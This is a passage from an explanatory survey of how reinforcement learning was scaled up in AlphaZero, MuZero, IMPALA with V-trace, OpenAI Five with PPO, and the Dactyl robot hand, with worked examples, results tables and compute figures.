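The compute used to train the earlier versions is harder to determine. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the 2016 program's policy-gradient stage took one day on 50 graphics processors, and its value network took one week on 50. AlphaGo Lee trained for longer, but Silver and colleagues do not list its training hardware. AlphaGo Lee was also a step towards the new method, since its value network learned from games that AlphaGo played with search, and DeepMind repeated that procedure several times.

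Silver's remark is fair as a comparison of finished programs, because better algorithms and network designs let AlphaGo Zero play much better on much less hardware. It is weaker as a general claim that algorithms matter more than computation. AlphaGo Zero did a huge amount of searching in training and stored part of what it found in the network, which is one reason it could play matches on only four chips. The new algorithm made that training compute useful, though not all of it may have been necessary, since later programs such as KataGo needed far less.

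### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with AlphaZero. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) ran the self-play games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs and trained the networks on 64 chips of the second generation.

AlphaZero was somewhat simpler than AlphaGo Zero. It continually updated a single network, and new versions didn't have to pass a 400-game test before generating data. It also didn't use the symmetries of the Go board, which chess and shogi lack, and it predicted an expected score instead of a probability of winning, to allow for draws. DeepMind trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go. "It worked out of the box," Silver said in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*. DeepMind kept the same settings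 for all three games, apart from the amount of exploration noise and the format of the inputs and outputs, which it based on each game's rules.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training on 5,000 chips, equivalent to more than two years on one chip. In a 100-game match with a minute per move, the fully trained program won 28 games and drew the other 72. In 1,200 games that DeepMind started from 12 popular human openings, it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24. In shogi, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Elmo in under two hours and won their match with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. In Go, it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

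AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Chess programs had relied for decades on alpha-beta search, which assumes that both sides play the best available move and gives the current position the value at the end of that line. If the evaluation function badly overrates one position, the error can pass up the tree to the current position. MCTS averages the values of many positions, so errors tend to cancel out. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging therefore works better with a neural network, whose evaluations are more sophisticated than those of a hand-written formula but sometimes wrong in unexpected ways.

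AlphaZero still needed the exact rules of each game to simulate future moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which instead learned its own model for looking ahead. MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

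## IMPALA and the separation of acting from learning

AlphaGo Zero could learn from games that slightly older networks had played, because each position came with the result of a search. Actor-critic agents have no search results to copy, so data from an out-of-date policy can bias their updates. IMPALA, which DeepMind published in February 2018, divides the work between machines that only play and a machine that only learns, and corrects for the outdated data.

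### Fast chips and slow simulators

A graphics processor is most efficient when it handles thousands of inputs together. A game simulator usually runs on an ordinary processor and has to wait for the agent's action before each step. In *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU*, Babaeizadeh, Frosio and colleagues (2016) wrote that the graphics processor is "mostly idle" if a single machine handles simulation, acting and learning. In *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clemente, Castejón and Chandra (2017) found that even with 32 copies of the Atari game Pong running in parallel, simulating the game took about half the time, while choosing actions and learning took 37%.

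Adding machines that play the game gives the chip more data to process but makes the data off-policy. Babaeizadeh and colleagues call the delay between producing data and learning from it "policy lag". An action that was likely when the agent chose it may have become very unlikely by the time the learner uses it. In the worst case, its probability falls to zero, the logarithm in the policy-gradient update becomes infinite, and training fails. More often, the update is unreliable because the data contains too many actions that training has since made less likely.

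### From Gorila to Ape-X

In distributed training, an actor is a process that plays the game and a learner is a process that computes updates to the network. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) introduced Gorila, which ran DQN with 100 actors and 100 learners. The learners sent gradients to a central parameter store, which discarded gradients that were too old. Gorila beat ordinary DQN in 41 of 49 Atari games with about half the training time. Before Gorila, nobody knew whether DQN would keep improving with more computation.

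*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which needed only one machine with 16 processor cores. Each core played its own copy of the game, computed gradients and applied them to a shared network without waiting for the others. Babaeizadeh and colleagues then built GA3C, a version that ran the network on a graphics processor. It processed data up to 45 times faster with a large network, but it had policy lag. They added a small constant, ε, to the action probabilities to keep their logarithms finite.

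Clemente and colleagues avoided the lag with a method now known as batched A2C. One network chooses actions for all the copies of the game, waits for every copy to finish its step, and learns from the results together. This works well for Atari games, which run quickly, but in a more complex game the whole batch has to wait for the slowest copy.

*Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) introduced Ape-X a month after IMPALA. Its 360 actors wrote their experience to a shared memory, and a single learner sampled the most surprising items more often. Ape-X extended DQN, which estimates the value of each action and tolerates old data better than a policy gradient does.

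### Sending experience instead of gradients

In IMPALA, each actor copies the learner's latest policy and plays a fixed number of steps with it, 100 in the main experiments. It then sends the learner the trajectory of states, actions and rewards, along with the probability its policy gave each action. The actor fetches the newest policy and starts again without waiting for the learner to use the trajectory.

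IMPALA's actors send trajectories, while A3C's workers send gradients. A gradient describes how to change one particular set of parameters, so it goes out of date once those parameters change. A trajectory remains an accurate record of what happened in the game, and the learner can compute a new gradient from it. Horgan and colleagues shared experience rather than gradients in Ape-X for the same reason.

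Training on whole trajectories also makes good use of a graphics processor, because the learner can run the network's image-processing layers on every step in a batch at once. A batch of 32 trajectories contains 3,200 steps, whereas a worker in A3C typically computes a gradient after only five actions.

### The V-trace correction

V-trace uses the recorded probabilities to correct the learner's estimates. Let μ be the behaviour policy that the actor followed and π the learner's current policy. For a trajectory of n steps starting in state s₀, the new target for the critic's estimate V(s₀) is

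v₀ = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ · (c₀ · c₁ · … · cₜ₋₁) · ρₜ · δₜ, summed from t = 0 to n − 1

where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) is the critic's one-step estimate of the advantage, and the product of the c weights is 1 at t = 0. Both weights come from the same ratio, but each has its own upper limit:

ρₜ = min(ρ̄, π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ)) and cₜ = min(c̄, π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ))

Suppose that a game ends after two steps, with γ = 0.9 and both limits set to 1:

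| Step | Reward | V(sₜ) | μ | π | π/μ | Weight | δₜ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1 + 0 − 0.6 = 0.40 |

The target is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.40 = 0.70. Without correction, every weight would be 1 and the target would be 0.90, the discounted reward the actor received. V-trace gives a lower figure because the current policy is half as likely to take the first action, so it would reach that reward less often.

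The limit ρ̄ determines which policy the critic learns to evaluate. Without a limit, the critic learns the value of the learner's current policy, π, but with a limit of 1 it learns the value of a policy between π and the actor's policy, μ. If step 1 had only two possible actions, the critic would learn the value of a policy that chooses the recorded action 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the actor's policy and 80% for the learner's. Espeholt and colleagues accepted this bias because the limit made the updates less noisy, and a limit of 1 worked better than 10 or 100.

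The c weights control how much a prediction error late in the trajectory changes the value estimates for earlier states. These weights multiply together, so ten uncapped ratios of 2 would scale the last error by 1,024. Capping each weight at c̄ prevents this. The choice of c̄ affects how quickly the critic learns, but not which values it converges to.

The policy update is the usual policy gradient, with advantage r₀ + γv₁ − V(s₀), multiplied by ρ₀. In the example, v₁ is 1.0, so the advantage is 0.4, and multiplying by ρ₀ halves it to 0.2. Without lag, every ratio is 1 and V-trace gives the ordinary multi-step target that A3C uses.

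Researchers had used ratios like these for years to learn from another policy's data. The closest earlier method, Retrace (2016), also truncated them, but it needed an estimate of the value of every action. V-trace works with the simpler state values that actor-critic methods already learn.

### How much the correction mattered

Espeholt and colleagues compared V-trace with three alternatives on five tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments that the agent sees in first person. The one-step correction multiplies the policy update by ρ but leaves the critic's targets uncorrected. The ε correction is similar to the one in GA3C. They also repeated the test with a replay memory, drawing half of every batch from older trajectories to increase the lag. Each cell gives the score without replay, then with it:

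| Correction | Water maze | Keys and doors | Laser tag | Finding goals | Collecting fruit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V-trace | 46.8 / 47.1 | 32.9 / 35.8 | 31.3 / 34.5 | 229.2 / 250.8 | 43.8 / 46.9 |
| One-step | 51.8 / 54.7 | 35.9 / 34.4 | 25.4 / 26.4 | 215.8 / 204.8 | 43.7 / 41.6 |
| ε | 44.2 / 30.4 | 27.3 / 30.2 | 4.3 / 3.9 | 107.7 / 101.5 | 41.5 / 37.6 |
| None | 40.3 / 35.0 | 29.1 / 21.1 | 5.0 / 2.8 | 94.9 / 85.0 | 16.1 / 11.2 |

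Without replay, the uncorrected agent reached 86% of V-trace's score in the water maze but only 16% in laser tag, so the harm from a small lag depends heavily on the task. The one-step correction recovered most of the loss and scored slightly better than V-trace on two tasks. V-trace was the only method that improved on all five tasks when replay was added, and it then had the best score on four of them. At IMPALA's normal lag, a simpler correction would have done nearly as well, and full V-trace was most useful for older data.

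### Faster training and better scores

IMPALA reached its record of 250,000 frames a second with a small neural network, using 500 CPUs and one GPU. A distributed version of A3C processed 46,000 to 50,000 frames a second on 200 CPUs. IMPALA was about five times as fast overall and about twice as fast per CPU.

The benefit of not waiting is clearest on a single machine. With a graphics processor, batched A2C reached 13,000 frames a second on a simple task, but only 5,500 on one where episodes varied in length and restarted slowly. IMPALA reached 21,000 on the first task and 24,000 on the second.

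The main test was DMLab-30, a collection of 30 DeepMind Lab tasks that include navigation, laser tag, memory tests and following written instructions. A single network had to learn all of them without being told which one it was playing. Scores on each task were scaled so that a random agent gets 0% and a human gets 100%, then capped at 100%. With the same deep network, IMPALA took about 10 hours to reach the average score that A3C approached after 7.5 days, roughly 18 times faster. IMPALA used fewer processes to play the tasks than A3C (150 against 210), but its learner ran on a graphics processor.

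| Agent | DMLab-30 score |
| --- | --- |
| A3C, deep network | 23.8% |
| IMPALA, small network | 37.1% |
| IMPALA, a separate deep network for each task | 44.5% |
| IMPALA, deep network | 46.5% |
| IMPALA, deep network with population-based training | 49.4% |
| The same with eight learners | 49.1% |

Population-based training runs many copies of the agent, replaces weak ones with copies of stronger ones and varies their settings as they learn. It accounts for about 3 points of the 26-point difference between the best IMPALA agent and A3C. IMPALA also learned more than A3C from the same number of frames, so most of the remaining difference is not due to speed alone.

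Using eight learners raised the deep network's speed from 30,000 to 210,000 frames a second, but the final score did not improve. Both agents trained on the same number of frames, so the extra chips saved time without adding experience. With Ape-X, Horgan and colleagues instead increased the number of actors from 8 to 256 while the learner made the same number of updates, and scores rose consistently. To check whether fresher data explained this, they used 32 actors and stored every item eight times, which refreshed the memory as quickly as 256 actors would. The scores were lower than with 256 actors, which means much of the benefit came from more varied experience. Extra compute can therefore have very different effects depending on whether it generates new experience or processes the same amount faster.

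### One network for many tasks

The best single network scored 49.4% on DMLab-30, while 30 specialist networks, one per task, averaged 44.5%. Part of this gap comes from population-based training, a tuning method the specialists did not use. Without it, the single network led by only 2 points. It did better than the specialists on 19 tasks, worse on 8 and the same on 3. The largest gains were in language and laser tag. When asked to pick out a described object, it scored 593, against 325 for the specialist and 390 for a human. On one foraging task with a fixed map, however, it scored 12 and the specialist scored 35. Neither approach scored anything on two tests taken from psychology, visual search and comparing items in sequence.

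Espeholt and colleagues also trained one network on 57 Atari games, using 200 million frames from each, or 11.4 billion in total. Its median score was 59.7% of human performance, which they describe as competitive with A3C using a separate small network for each game. But IMPALA networks trained on single games did far better, with a mean score of 958% of human performance, compared with 177% for the shared network. Sharing a network probably helped on DMLab-30 but not on Atari because the DMLab-30 tasks have the same first-person view and controls, whereas Atari games have little in common visually or in their rules. Higher throughput also didn't help with exploration in Montezuma's Revenge, where both the shared network and the single-game network scored zero.

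### What scaling required and what followed

IMPALA supports only part of the claim that existing algorithms scale. DeepMind needed a new way to organise the machines and a new correction, V-trace, to use them well. But the policy gradient, the critic and the bonus for trying varied actions came from A3C, and V-trace leaves the targets unchanged when the data comes from the current policy.

IMPALA needed the V-trace correction because it let actors run ahead of the learner. *Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports large speed-ups on a single machine with several graphics processors, without changing the algorithms. In *High-Throughput Synchronous Deep RL* (2020), a synchronous system beat a V-trace agent at simulated football, with an average goal difference of 3.55 against 1.50 after 20 million steps. Both systems used only 16 copies of the game and one graphics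 processor, so the result may not hold with hundreds of machines.

OpenAI's Rapid system, which trained OpenAI Five, also separated actors from learners but used PPO. AlphaStar later used V-trace. *SEED RL* (Espeholt, Marinier and colleagues, 2019), from Google, kept V-trace but moved the choice of actions from the actors to the learner. IMPALA's actors run the network on CPUs, which are slow at it, and keep downloading new parameters. In one example, with 100,000 observations a second and a 30-megabyte network, the system would have to move 148 gigabytes a second, of which only 2 are observations. SEED's actors only run the game, sending each observation to the learner and getting an action back.

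SEED reached 2.4 million frames a second on 64 TPU cores, 80 times the speed of the IMPALA set-up in the same comparison, but that run used much larger batches and needed far more frames to reach the same score. In the experiments where costs were compared, SEED cut them by 40% to 80%. By 2023, IMPALA's layout and SEED's had become the two usual starting points for large systems, and *SRL* (2023) compares both with a design for more than 10,000 processor cores. Policy lag has since become a problem again in the asynchronous training of language models.

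## How OpenAI Five scaled a standard algorithm to Dota 2

OpenAI chose Dota 2 because the game seemed out of reach for existing reinforcement learning, and the company hoped that attempting it would force its researchers to invent better methods. After beating the world champions, OpenAI (2019) wrote that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale." The learning algorithm was PPO, which OpenAI researchers had published in July 2017. To run it on thousands of machines, the company built a distributed system named Rapid.

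### What makes Dota 2 hard

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and each player controls one hero. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. Heroes fight, collect gold and spend it on items that make them stronger.

A typical game lasts 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, so it makes about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with around 150 moves in Go. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and has to infer what the enemy is doing elsewhere. At an average step, a hero has 8,000 to 80,000 available actions, depending on the hero, while a Go player has about 250. There are so many because a basic action, such as an attack or a spell, combines with a choice of target, position and timing. The network chooses these parts separately, so it doesn't have to score up to 80,000 combinations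 at once.

The game is also slow to simulate. OpenAI (2018) noted that Dota's game logic takes milliseconds per frame, whereas a chess or Go engine needs nanoseconds. Valve, the game's developer, also changes the rules about every two weeks. OpenAI Five receives the game state as around 16,000 numbers instead of screen images, partly because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed for training.

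### PPO's clipped update

Early in the project OpenAI considered Q-learning, evolutionary strategies and other policy-gradient methods. PPO was the first to make progress.

The basic policy gradient takes one step on each batch of data and then needs new data. Further steps on the same batch can push the policy far away from the one that produced it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, remove the incentive to go that far. For each action, PPO divides the probability under the new policy by the probability under the old one, and then maximises

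L = min( ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

A is the advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

In the earlier example of a state with two equally likely actions, left earns a reward of 1 and right earns 0, so trying left gives A = 0.5. The ratio starts at 1, where the first step is the same as an ordinary policy-gradient step. That step raises the probability of left from 0.50 to 0.62 and the ratio to 1.24, and the clip does not stop it from overshooting 1.2. The unclipped term is now 1.24 × 0.5 = 0.62 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.60. The minimum is 0.60, which stays the same however much more likely left becomes, so further steps on this data change nothing. Without the clip, two more steps would raise the probability of left to 0.80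 based on a single try.

Taking the minimum matters when the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, for instance because updates for other states changed this one too:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Effect of the next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.5 | 1.24 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
| +0.5 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Makes the action more likely |
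| −0.5 | 0.70 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.40 | None |
| −0.5 | 1.50 | −0.75 | −0.60 | −0.75 | Makes the action less likely |

PPO therefore stops reinforcing a policy change that is already large and in the right direction, but it still corrects a change in the wrong direction, whatever its size. The full objective also includes a term for training the critic and a small bonus for keeping the policy random enough to explore.

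Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, using a policy network with two layers of 64 units. They scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clip or penalty. It was simple and reliable, but not clearly the strongest algorithm available. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the best average score over all of training in 30, but a rival method, ACER, had the best final score in 28, to PPO's 19.

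### From the game to the update and back

Rapid divides the work among four kinds of machine (Berner et al.). Rollout machines run the games on 80,000 to 172,800 CPUs. They send each observation to a separate pool of up to 1,440 graphics processors (GPUs), which run the network on about 60 observations at a time and send back actions. IMPALA's actors had to run their network on CPUs.

The game runs on to the next step while the model computes an action, so each action responds to the observation before the latest one. This keeps both the machines running the games and the machines computing the actions busy, and gives the agent an average reaction time of 217 milliseconds. The games run at half speed because each machine can then run slightly more than twice as many at once.

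After every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, a rollout machine sends its data to the optimisers, the GPUs that compute the updates. Each optimiser draws 120 random samples of 16 consecutive steps. With 1,536 optimisers, the most that OpenAI used, a batch contains 2,949,120 steps, or nearly 150 full games. The optimisers average their gradients and all apply the same update. Every 32 updates, they publish a new version of the network to a central store called the controller, and the GPUs that choose actions fetch it.

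The agent plays 20% of its games against past versions of itself. The system gives each version a quality score and picks those with high scores more often. A version's score falls when the current agent beats it and stays the same when the version wins. The agent therefore faces versions that still challenge it more often than versions it beats easily.

Five copies of one network control the five heroes. Most of the network's 159 million parameters (84%) belong to a single LSTM, a layer that carries memory from one step to the next. The agent needs this memory because much of the map is hidden. Each copy has its own memory and an input identifying its hero. To encourage teamwork, OpenAI mixed each hero's own reward with the team's average and raised the team's share from 30% to 100% during training. In short tests, heroes that received only their own rewards learned fastest at the very start,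 but weighting individual and team rewards equally worked best a little later.

### Continuing a run when the game changes

OpenAI Five trained for 180 days over ten months, and both the game and the network changed during that time. Restarting training after each change would have been too slow. For example, OpenAI switched to a new version of the game only eight days before the match with the world champions. OpenAI therefore transferred the trained parameters to each new set-up, using a group of methods it called surgery.

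The engineers want the new network to play exactly as the old one did until training resumes. To add an input, such as the time until a certain resource appears, they set its weights to zero. The input has no effect at first, and training increases the weights if the information is useful. To add units inside the network, they give the connections into the new units random weights and the connections out of them zero weights. The later layers then compute the same result as before, and the random weights make the new units different enough to learn different things.

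Doubling the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units was harder because its output feeds back into it at the next step. OpenAI gave the new units small random weights, since zero weights would have left them identical and large random ones would have disturbed the agent's play. It chose the largest scale that did not noticeably lower the agent's rating.

OpenAI had to introduce new actions gradually. When it suddenly gave the network control of buyback, which revives a dead hero in exchange for gold, the agent used it badly. The agent then began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback. The engineers solved this by giving the network control of buyback in a small share of games at first and slowly increasing that share to 100%.

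Berner and colleagues count over twenty surgeries, while *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (2019), OpenAI's paper on automating the method, counts 18 major ones. Retraining for two months after each of twenty changes would have taken 40 months, though the team would probably have made fewer changes. Surgery also left old inputs in the network because the tools could not easily remove them. A team member discovered by accident that setting 128 leftover parameters to zero made the agent win about 55% of games against its unmodified self, an improvement that training had not found on its own.

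### Larger batches and fresher data

OpenAI could not afford to repeat a run of this size, so it studied the training system in runs of about a week with a batch of 123,000 steps. In each test, it changed one setting and compared how many versions of the network training took to reach a given TrueSkill rating. Four runs with identical settings differed by about 2 points, but OpenAI ran most variants only once. The highest rating used in these comparisons was 175, well below the 254 of the agent that beat the world champions.

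Increasing the batch eightfold, to 983,000 steps, made training about 2.5 times as fast. It took eight times as many machines, so reaching the same rating required roughly 3.2 times as much computation. The speed-up was greater at a rating of 175 than at 100, so this extra computation may shrink as the agent improves. OpenAI used the same learning rate for every batch size, and tuning it might have improved the results for larger batches.

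OpenAI tested the effect of old data by holding it in a queue before passing it to the optimisers. A delay of about eight versions, which is only a few minutes in a run that lasts for months, slowed learning significantly. The final system kept data no more than about one version old. IMPALA corrected for old data instead, and Berner and colleagues suggest that an algorithm more tolerant of it might have improved OpenAI Five.

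Using data more than once also hurt training. OpenAI reduced the number of rollout machines while the optimisers kept working at the same speed, so each sample entered more batches. Using each sample two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning. With about six uses per sample, the agent appeared to stop improving before it reached a rating of 75, which is worse than OpenAI's simple hand-written program. Some of this harm may have come from having fewer games in progress, which made the data less varied. PPO's designers intended it to make several passes over each batch, but at this scale OpenAI got better results by using data about once.

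OpenAI also compared its asynchronous system with a synchronous one that used only fresh data, at most once. The two learned about equally well per update, but the asynchronous system reached a rating of 150 nearly three times faster. Keeping the delay short gave OpenAI most of the speed of asynchronous training with little loss in learning.

### How far ahead the agent looks

The horizon is the length of a step divided by 1 − γ because the weights on all future steps, 1 + γ + γ² + …, add up to 1 / (1 − γ). An agent that discounts at γ therefore values an endless, steady stream of rewards as much as an undiscounted stream that lasts 1 / (1 − γ) steps. A reward one horizon away has 37% of its undiscounted weight, and the half-life is about 0.69 times the horizon. The half-life of five minutes in OpenAI's June 2018 announcement corresponds to a horizon of just over seven minutes.

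To test whether long horizons helped, OpenAI took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with five different ones:

| Horizon | γ | Half-life | Weight of a reward six minutes away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 seconds | 0.9970 | 31 seconds | 0.03% |
| 90 seconds | 0.9985 | 62 seconds | 2% |
| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | 2.1 minutes | 14% |
| 6 minutes | 0.9996 | 4.2 minutes | 37% |
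| 12 minutes | 0.9998 | 8.3 minutes | 61% |

Longer horizons produced a higher win rate against the agent the runs had started from. The gains shrank as the horizon grew, but continued up to 6 to 12 minutes. A twelve-minute horizon spans 5,400 decisions, and the agent handled it without a separate policy for setting long-term goals.

OpenAI Five relied heavily on its critic to link actions to distant rewards, so the policy gradient did not have to connect every decision directly to the end of the game. The advantage estimate adds up the critic's errors over the steps following an action, but reduces the weight of each error by at least 5% per step, leaving less than 5% of the weight after eight seconds. The agent can therefore learn that an action helps ten minutes later only if the critic's estimate rises soon after the action.

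### From one-on-one games to the world champions

OpenAI's first Dota project was a bot for the one-on-one version of the game. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) reports that the bot learned from scratch by self-play, without tree search or imitation of human players. It improved quickly, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017). In early June it beat a tester near the bottom 15% of players, and on 8 July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional. Between 7 and 10 August it beat five current or former professionals, including Arteezy 10–0 and SumaiL, the top one-on-one player, 6–0. On 11 August it beat former world champion Dendi 2–0 on stage at The International, as Morris (2017) reported in Fortune.

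That week, the bot lost a game to the professional Pajkatt, who had bought an unusual item early on, so OpenAI added that choice to the bot's training. Visitors to the tournament later found other tactics that beat it. OpenAI had also downloaded 5.8 million expert games and named imitation as one way to start on the five-player game, but OpenAI Five did not learn its play from those games.

The five-player agent had the following results against strong teams:

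| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret, in private | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars, at The International | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium, in private | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports, in private | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance, in private | 3–0 |
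| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

The audience chose the agent's heroes for the third game of the first match, and the agent lost (OpenAI, 2018). Before the game began, the agent's estimate of its chance of winning was 2.9%.

The two defeats at The International came after 52 and 45 minutes. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* describes how both human teams trapped the agent's heroes in situations they could not escape. Shortly before the event, OpenAI had also made the rules more realistic by replacing each hero's invulnerable item courier with one vulnerable courier for the whole team. The agent had only six days to train with this change. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the company did not think the change caused the defeats, and that it wanted more training, fewer bugs and less hand-written logic. Berner and colleagues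 add that the team repeatedly changed the learning rate by hand in the last few days, which they came to regard as a mistake.

After the win over OG, OpenAI attributed the improvement since the previous August to one major change, "8x more training compute." Most of its machines were already working on OpenAI Five, so it had increased compute by training the agent for longer. The new agent had played about 45,000 years of Dota, up from 10,000, and it beat the old one in 99.9% of games. OpenAI acknowledged that this comparison favoured the new agent, because the old one had trained on an earlier version of the game.

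OpenAI also changed the agent while increasing compute. Three days after the second defeat, OpenAI doubled the size of the LSTM, raising the number of parameters from 44 million to 157 million. The larger network helps explain why compute grew eightfold while experience grew only 4.5 times. Over the following months, OpenAI also gave the network more information about the game and control of more actions. The win over OG therefore doesn't show how the August agent would have performed with eight times the compute and no other changes.

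### Training again from scratch

In May 2019 OpenAI began a second training run, called Rerun, with new random parameters and the final version of the game, network and code. It took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the 770 that OpenAI Five had used by its match with OG. It used 512 optimisers and needed only four planned changes to the training settings. When OpenAI stopped it, Rerun was beating the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games and was still improving.

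Rerun weakens OpenAI's explanation of the win over OG. If the champion version used eight times as much compute as the version that lost in August 2018, the losing version used about 100 petaflop/s-days. Rerun used only about 1.5 times that amount and became much stronger than the champion version. During the original run, OpenAI had gradually learned which information to provide, which settings to use and which bugs to fix. Some of the bugs were serious, such as one in the code that beat amateur teams in June 2018, which heavily penalised heroes for reaching level 25.

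Part of Rerun's advantage may instead come from avoiding the damage that surgery did. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the original agent levelled off at a lower skill than one trained from scratch. But the order in which changes were made could also help. While reproducing the result, the team found that the agent could go into decline if one powerful item, the Divine Rapier, was available from the start. The original agent met the item only after months of training and had no such trouble.

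The figure of 770 petaflop/s-days also depends on how OpenAI counted. If OpenAI had restarted training from scratch halfway through, the total for the final agent would have excluded the compute used before the restart, even though the project would have used the same machines for the same time. Berner and colleagues therefore advise taking the number "with a large grain of salt", but they consider Rerun's figure sound.

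Rerun used the same PPO update as the original, so the know-how that reduced its compute did not include a new learning rule. It still needed about 19 times the compute of the one-on-one bot. Berner and colleagues estimate that training it with the smaller batch from their tests would have taken at least five months instead of two.

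## How a robot hand was trained in randomised simulation

OpenAI Five trained on the same software it later played its matches on, so what it learned carried over directly. A robot has no exact simulation of the real world to train in. In 2018 OpenAI nevertheless used Rapid and PPO to train Dactyl, a system that controls a five-fingered robot hand, entirely in simulation. Dactyl then ran on a real hand with no further training.

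### Too slow on the robot, too inaccurate in simulation

The hand has 24 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, while a typical robot arm has seven. Dactyl has to turn a block in the palm to within about 23 degrees of a random target orientation, and then repeat this with a new target. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, spends 80 seconds on one target or reaches 50 targets in a row. The policy receives a reward for turning the block towards the target, a bonus of 5 for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block.

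*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker et al., 2018) reports that learning this in a single fixed simulation took about three years of simulated experience. A real hand would need about three years of continuous use to gather the same experience, and OpenAI's hand often broke even during tests. Earlier groups that trained on real hands could run only a handful of trials, which restricted them to very simple policies.

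Simulators produce experience quickly but get the physics wrong. The one OpenAI used treats objects as rigid, so it cannot reproduce the soft rubber on the fingertips or the stretching of the tendons that move the joints. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) adds that friction and damping are hard to measure and change as the robot wears. A policy trained in a single inaccurate simulation can learn to depend on that simulation's errors.

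Domain randomisation trains the policy in many simulations that are inaccurate in different ways. If the policy can cope with all of them, the real hand should look like one more variation. OpenAI and other groups had already used the technique to locate objects, fly drones and control simpler robots. At the start of each episode, OpenAI drew new values for the physical properties, many of them centred on values calibrated to the real hand:

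| Property | Range, relative to the starting value |
| --- | --- |
| Size of the block | 95% to 105% |
| Mass of the block and parts of the hand | 50% to 150% |
| Surface friction | 70% to 130% |
| Motor force | 75% to 150% |
| Joint damping | 30% to 300% |

OpenAI also varied gravity, delayed the policy's actions, added noise to its measurements and gave the block small random pushes. It did not use the hand's touch sensors because their readings depend partly on air pressure and temperature, which would have been hard to simulate.

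### Memory, vision and practice

Most of the randomised properties stay fixed throughout an episode, so a policy with memory can infer them and adjust. Dactyl's policy used an LSTM, as OpenAI Five's did. After five seconds of simulated handling, Andrychowicz and colleagues could correctly predict from the LSTM's state whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, although they had never trained the LSTM to record size. Without randomisation, policies with and without memory learned equally well.

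The critic received exact positions and velocities from the simulator, including some that the real robot cannot measure reliably. OpenAI could do this because only the policy runs on the robot. A separate vision network, trained on rendered images with random lighting, materials and camera angles, estimated the block's position and orientation from three cameras. Its average error was 2.7 degrees and 3.1 millimetres on rendered images, and 5.0 degrees and 9.3 millimetres on real ones. The system still needed motion capture to locate the fingertips.

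With 6,144 CPU cores and 8 GPUs, Rapid generated about 100 years of simulated experience in 50 hours. Matching that rate would take around 17,500 real hands running nonstop. *A robotic hand can juggle a cube—with lots of training* (Nakashima, 2018) reports that OpenAI paid Google $3,500 for the computing. Learning the same skill without randomisation took only three years of experience, so nearly all of the 100 years went into making the policy robust.

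OpenAI then counted how many targets in a row the real hand reached, with ten trials for each policy:

| Training | Median | Best trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All randomisations | 13 | 50 |
| All randomisations, block located by cameras | 11.5 | 46 |
| All randomisations, policy without memory | 3.5 | 15 |
| No variation in physical properties | 2 | 7 |
| No delays, random pushes or similar effects | 2 | 16 |
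| No randomisation | 0 | 6 |

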